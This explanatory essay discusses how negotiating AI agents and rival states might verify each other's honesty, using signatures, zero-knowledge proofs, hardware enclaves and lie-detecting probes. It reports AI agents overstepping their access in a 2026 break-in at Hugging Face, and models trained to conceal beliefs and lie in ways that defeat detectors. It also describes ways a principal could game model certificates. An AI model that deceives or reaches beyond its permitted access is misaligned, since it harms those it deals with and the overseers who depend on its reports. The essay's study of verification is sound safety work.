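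Even an agreement that both sides keep can be bad for the weaker one. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a powerful party that sets the terms and a weaker one that holds private information. If the powerful party learns that information, it can offer terms that are only just better for the weaker party than walking away, like the seller that learned a buyer's value. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can prevent this by covering the terms as well as the disclosure, as when B commits to an offer of 0.75 before the inspectors arrive. But their theorem allows many bargains, including ones that leave the weaker side barely better off than under punishment, and it doesn't determine which one the two sides will choose.

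### An opponent that wants to fight

All these arrangements assume that both sides prefer an honest settlement to a breakdown. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over a territory worth 1. Fighting would do A damage worth 0.1, so A will accept any share above 0.4. But suppose B's leaders value the war itself at 0.15, perhaps because it keeps them in power. They would then demand at least 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. That leaves A with at most 0.35, so no division satisfies both.

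If B already wants a war, complete honesty can't create a settlement, and ending honesty wouldn't punish B. B may even accuse A of lying to give itself a reason to attack. A can still protect itself by disclosing information only if B commits to peace. B would refuse, so it would learn nothing about A's weak point, and its refusal would warn A to prepare its defences. This protection would fail if B were willing to make the commitment and had some way to break it.

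## Can an opponent verify that an agent is honest?

When the purchasing agent claims to have an $80 quotation, the supplier could ask to see it, ask which model wrote the message, or ask for evidence that this model doesn't lie. The answers may conflict, because a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth and an honest model can repeat a falsehood that its principal told it.

The supplier's best check is to see the rival firm's quotation itself, because then the supplier doesn't need to trust the purchasing agent. The rival can sign the quotation with a secret digital key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature is strong evidence that the rival issued the quotation, even if the purchasing agent has lied in every earlier deal. Similarly, inspectors who can count an army's tanks don't need to rely on its reputation for honesty.

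An opponent can inspect only what already exists, so it can't verify a promise to stop shelling next week. Sometimes a party can back a promise with an action that can be checked now, such as depositing a payment with a bank before the goods arrive or moving its guns out of range. Genuine evidence can also mislead. For example, a negotiator might show a real $80 quotation that is for a worse part.

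### Proving a budget without revealing it

Inspection also reveals secrets. A supplier that sees the $80 quotation knows it can probably win the order at $79. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one side prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about it.

Suppose the manufacturer has a budget of $82 and its agent wants to prove that it is no more than $85. The agent first seals the number 82 in a code that hides it and that the agent can't later open as a different number. It calculates C = 82 × G + r × H, where G and H are public values in a special kind of arithmetic and r is a secret random number. The supplier can then calculate 85 × G − C by itself, which gives it a sealed version of 85 − 82 = 3 without revealing the 3.

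The agent has to prove that the hidden difference isn't negative. It writes 3 as seven binary digits, 0000011, seals each digit separately, and proves that each one is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The supplier checks that the digits, multiplied by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the sealed difference. Seven binary digits can only make a number from 0 to 127, so the difference can't be negative. The agent does the same for the budget. If the budget were $90, the difference would be −5, and the agent couldn't complete the proof because no seven binary digits add up to −5.

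*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. In the main example, one agent proves that a client's private order of $7.35 million is within a $10 million limit. A compact version of the proof is 608 bytes, and one ordinary processor core can produce it in 6.2 milliseconds and check it in 1 millisecond. In a test of a slower version, all 2,000 random attempts to forge part of a proof failed.

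A proof reveals more in a negotiation than in that example, where a governance team fixes the $10 million limit in advance. If buyers chose their own thresholds, a supplier that saw a proof of "at most $85" would guess, because of unravelling, that the budget was close to $85. If the supplier chose the thresholds, it could identify any whole-dollar budget from $70 to $100 with five yes-or-no answers.

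A more serious gap is that the proof covers only the number the agent sealed. The agent could seal 82 when its real budget was $100. To address this, Gopalakrishna prefers to produce the proof where the original record is kept and have the record-holder sign the sealed number. A bank, for example, could sign a sealed version of the manufacturer's balance. Even then, the supplier wouldn't know the most the manufacturer would pay, since the manufacturer might have another account or be able to borrow. These proofs are better suited to facts that a trusted outsider records, such as a balance or a delivery, than to a party's private limit.

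Many claims in a negotiation can't be expressed as a number. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) run a language model inside a sealed part of a computer, where it answers questions about one party's private documents. The supplier could ask whether any rival had offered comparable parts for less than $85 and get an answer without learning the rival's name. They trained the model to resist requests for protected details and added a monitor that rewrites answers that would reveal them. They report negligible leakage in their prototype. But the model's answer could still be wrong, either because it misjudged the documents or because one of them was forged.

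### Which model wrote the message?

Checking every claim can cost more than a deal is worth. If a negotiation contained 40 claims and each cost $1 to check, the $40 total would exceed the $30 that the manufacturer and supplier can gain between them. Evans and colleagues point out that a reliable standard of truthfulness would avoid this cost, because listeners could believe a system without checking each statement. But listeners would need to know that the system met the standard.

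Evans and colleagues propose bodies that would test AI systems and certify the truthful ones. A user would then check that a particular company deployed the system, that the company claims the system is certified, that a well-known body has certified one of the company's systems, and that no body has ever revoked a certification from the company. Companies could have their systems sign each message with a secret key. The certifying bodies are only a proposal, but digital signatures are ordinary technology. Signatures would let a supplier confirm that a message labelled as an authorised statement came from the manufacturer, and let an enemy confirm that a ceasefire offer came from the government it claimed to represent.

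A digital signature shows who sent a message but not which model wrote it. A company could have one model certified and deploy another. In 2021, Evans and colleagues knew of no general solution that didn't require users to trust some part of the company's hardware or software. As an alternative, they suggested auditing companies occasionally and punishing them severely for switching models.

Trusted hardware now lets an outsider check which program a computer is running, through a process called remote attestation. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the computer that isolates it from all other software on the machine, including software the owner controls. When the enclave loads the program, the hardware calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The outsider then sends a new random number, and the hardware signs the fingerprint and the number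 with a key that the outsider can trace to the hardware's maker. The outsider compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old signature. Two agents that condition their behaviour on each other's code could use remote attestation to check that code.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used an Amazon enclave to prove that a public safety filter had checked an agent's replies, while keeping the agent and its instructions secret. They simulated 210 attacks by altering the filter's code, the certificate or the reply, and the checks caught every one. The enclave made replies about a third slower and needed a server costing $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, which is still trivial for a factory's purchasing.

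The certificate doesn't prove that a reply is true. One filter that Jin and colleagues used, an automated fact-checker, caught 81% of false answers, but it searches the web, so it couldn't check a private quotation. The agent also used a GPT-5.1 model running outside the enclave, so the recipient still had to trust the company that ran the model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that runs the model inside the enclave. The enclave tests the model and signs its score, then signs each later reply in a way that links it to that model and score. A supplier could use this to confirm that the model that wrote a message had passed a particular honesty test.

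The large AI companies don't yet offer ordinary customers models that run in enclaves. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), cloud providers sell reliable enclaves, but Google's and Amazon's main AI model services don't use them, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document a service that does, although Anthropic published a technical report on the method in 2025. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if the law required enclaves. Researchers disagree about whether enclaves are practical for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says memory limits and slow performance rule them out, whereas Duddu and He say newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves make the method practical.

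A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced a reply without trusted hardware, but it is much slower. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation and detects whether a company used a model that behaves substantially differently from the one it promised. A model altered slightly to lie only about prices might pass this check.

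### Why knowing the model isn't enough

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the manufacturer writes the model's prompt and could tell it to pretend to be a buyer with many offers. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that deal with other organisations, therefore requires that outsiders can check both the model and its prompt.

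The manufacturer could also misinform the model, as in the earlier case of the manager who invented a rival's quotation.

The manufacturer could even misuse an unaltered model with accurate information, by generating many replies and sending the one it liked best. If the model makes a mistake that favors the manufacturer in 1% of its replies, generating 100 replies gives a 63% chance of at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the reply containing it could carry a valid certificate. To prevent this, the enclave would have to send its first reply directly to the supplier or record in the certificate how many replies it had produced.

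Showing the supplier everything the model read would expose most of these tricks, but would also reveal the $100 limit. A better design might be a public program that accepts only a few kinds of private input, such as a price limit and a quantity. The supplier could check the program and confirm that it left no room for secret instructions. The buyer could still enter a false limit, but the program could be written to mention rival quotations only if the rival had signed them.

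### Does the model have a policy of not lying?

The simplest test is to talk to the model many times and count its lies. Suppose it lies in one conversation in 1,000. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no lies, and needs about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. If the model lies only about contracts worth more than $1 million, a test with smaller contracts will not reveal those lies.

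Evans and colleagues also suggest searching for the situations in which a system behaves worst. They doubt that any system could avoid all negligent falsehoods in these situations, but think one might meet a weaker requirement, such as never lying to hide an earlier mistake. Meeting that requirement would be valuable to an enemy after an accidental breach of a ceasefire.

Researchers have also built lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on examples of the model lying and telling the truth. A probe might reveal a tendency to lie that ordinary questioning would not.

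In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They also rechecked a 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. They found that the published code set the alarm threshold incorrectly. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

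The detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's sex. One model used feminine endings when translating a user's words into French, but denied knowing her sex when she asked. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models.

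A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82. That score is inflated because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. A manufacturer that let a supplier's detector read its agent's reasoning would also reveal its own price limit.

Bargaining may be especially hard for lie detectors because bargaining agents often have a role to play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They concluded that current probes are "far from reliable". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes could distinguish a model instructed to deceive from one instructed to be honest, even when the answers they examined made no claim. A probe might therefore flag a purchasing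 agent that was allowed to bluff even when its claims were true.

### What an alarm means when lies are rare

Suppose a supplier could use the probe that catches 73.2% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how often agents lie. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 statements contain 100 lies, and the probe catches about 73 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest statements. So only about 7% of the alarms (73 out of 1,072) would come from lies.

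| Share of statements that are lies | Chance that a flagged statement is a lie | Chance that an unflagged statement is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 0.27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.03% |

The probe is more useful for clearing statements than for proving lies. In a market where one statement in ten is a lie, a supplier could trust an unflagged claim much more than it could without the probe. But where lies are rare, most of the agents the probe flagged would be honest, so a single alarm would not prove a lie.

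False alarms could also destroy a reciprocal agreement. In the repeated sealed-bid game, no agent would stay honest if false accusations ended the agreement in more than 32% of rounds. If each round contained 40 honest statements and the probe's errors were independent, the probe would wrongly flag at least one in 33% of rounds (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The two sides would need to respond to an alarm by asking for evidence rather than retaliating.

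These calculations probably overstate how well the probe would work. Its false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary answers, not negotiations, and it might do worse on an agent that had learned to lie in training.

### Would a rival allow the tests?

An outsider needs access to a model's internal activity to use a probe. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps. They trained probes on four models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, starting with the text alone and adding internal data step by step. Access to the internal layer nearest the output was crucial for detecting lies, while deeper layers added little. More access didn't always help with types of lie that the probe hadn't seen in training.

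Outsiders who can read only a model's text may not always be much worse off than those who can probe its internals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that comparisons between probes and text-based monitors have given mixed results.

Companies resist giving outsiders internal access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Even after a serious incident, access can be limited. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A business rival or an enemy would presumably get less access.

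A neutral enclave could run the test without giving either side the other's secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology test questions. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and the test took less than two hours. However, both the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public. A rival's lie detector could run the same way and return only an alarm, but this would be a new use of the method.

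Some researchers would put the whole negotiation in an enclave. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who has to describe an idea to sell it, although the investor could then take it without paying. Their agents meet inside an enclave, where the inventor's agent can disclose everything, and the enclave's program controls both the payment and what information leaves. The sealed box in which two agents examine each other's code works similarly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses programs that run once and then verifiably delete their secrets.

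Breaking into the enclave still has to cost more than the secrets inside are worth. *NDAI Agreements* finds that an inventor should disclose only part of an idea whose value exceeds what the enclave can protect. If breaking in cost $1 million, a buyer's $100 price limit would be safe, but a plan of attack worth more than $1 million would not be.

AI auditors could also check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical auditor that reads one organisation's files, answers questions both sides have agreed on, and then deletes the files. The post calls this technologically difficult because the most useful versions would need very high reliability.

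Enclaves work less well between enemy states, because both sides must trust the company that makes the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rivals would probably find it hard to trust existing chips. It suggests a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps with staff who have little outside contact, and estimates that this could take one to six years. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need trusted chips, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that existing proofs don't hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

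Arms control relies on simpler checks, such as satellite observations and other physical measurements that experts can confirm for themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for reading a model's internal workings aren't yet conclusive enough to convince all experts. But two enemies can agree a ceasefire without examining each other's models. They can check that a government signed the offer and watch whether the guns move, much as treaty inspectors measure missiles without having to trust the diplomats who negotiated the treaty.
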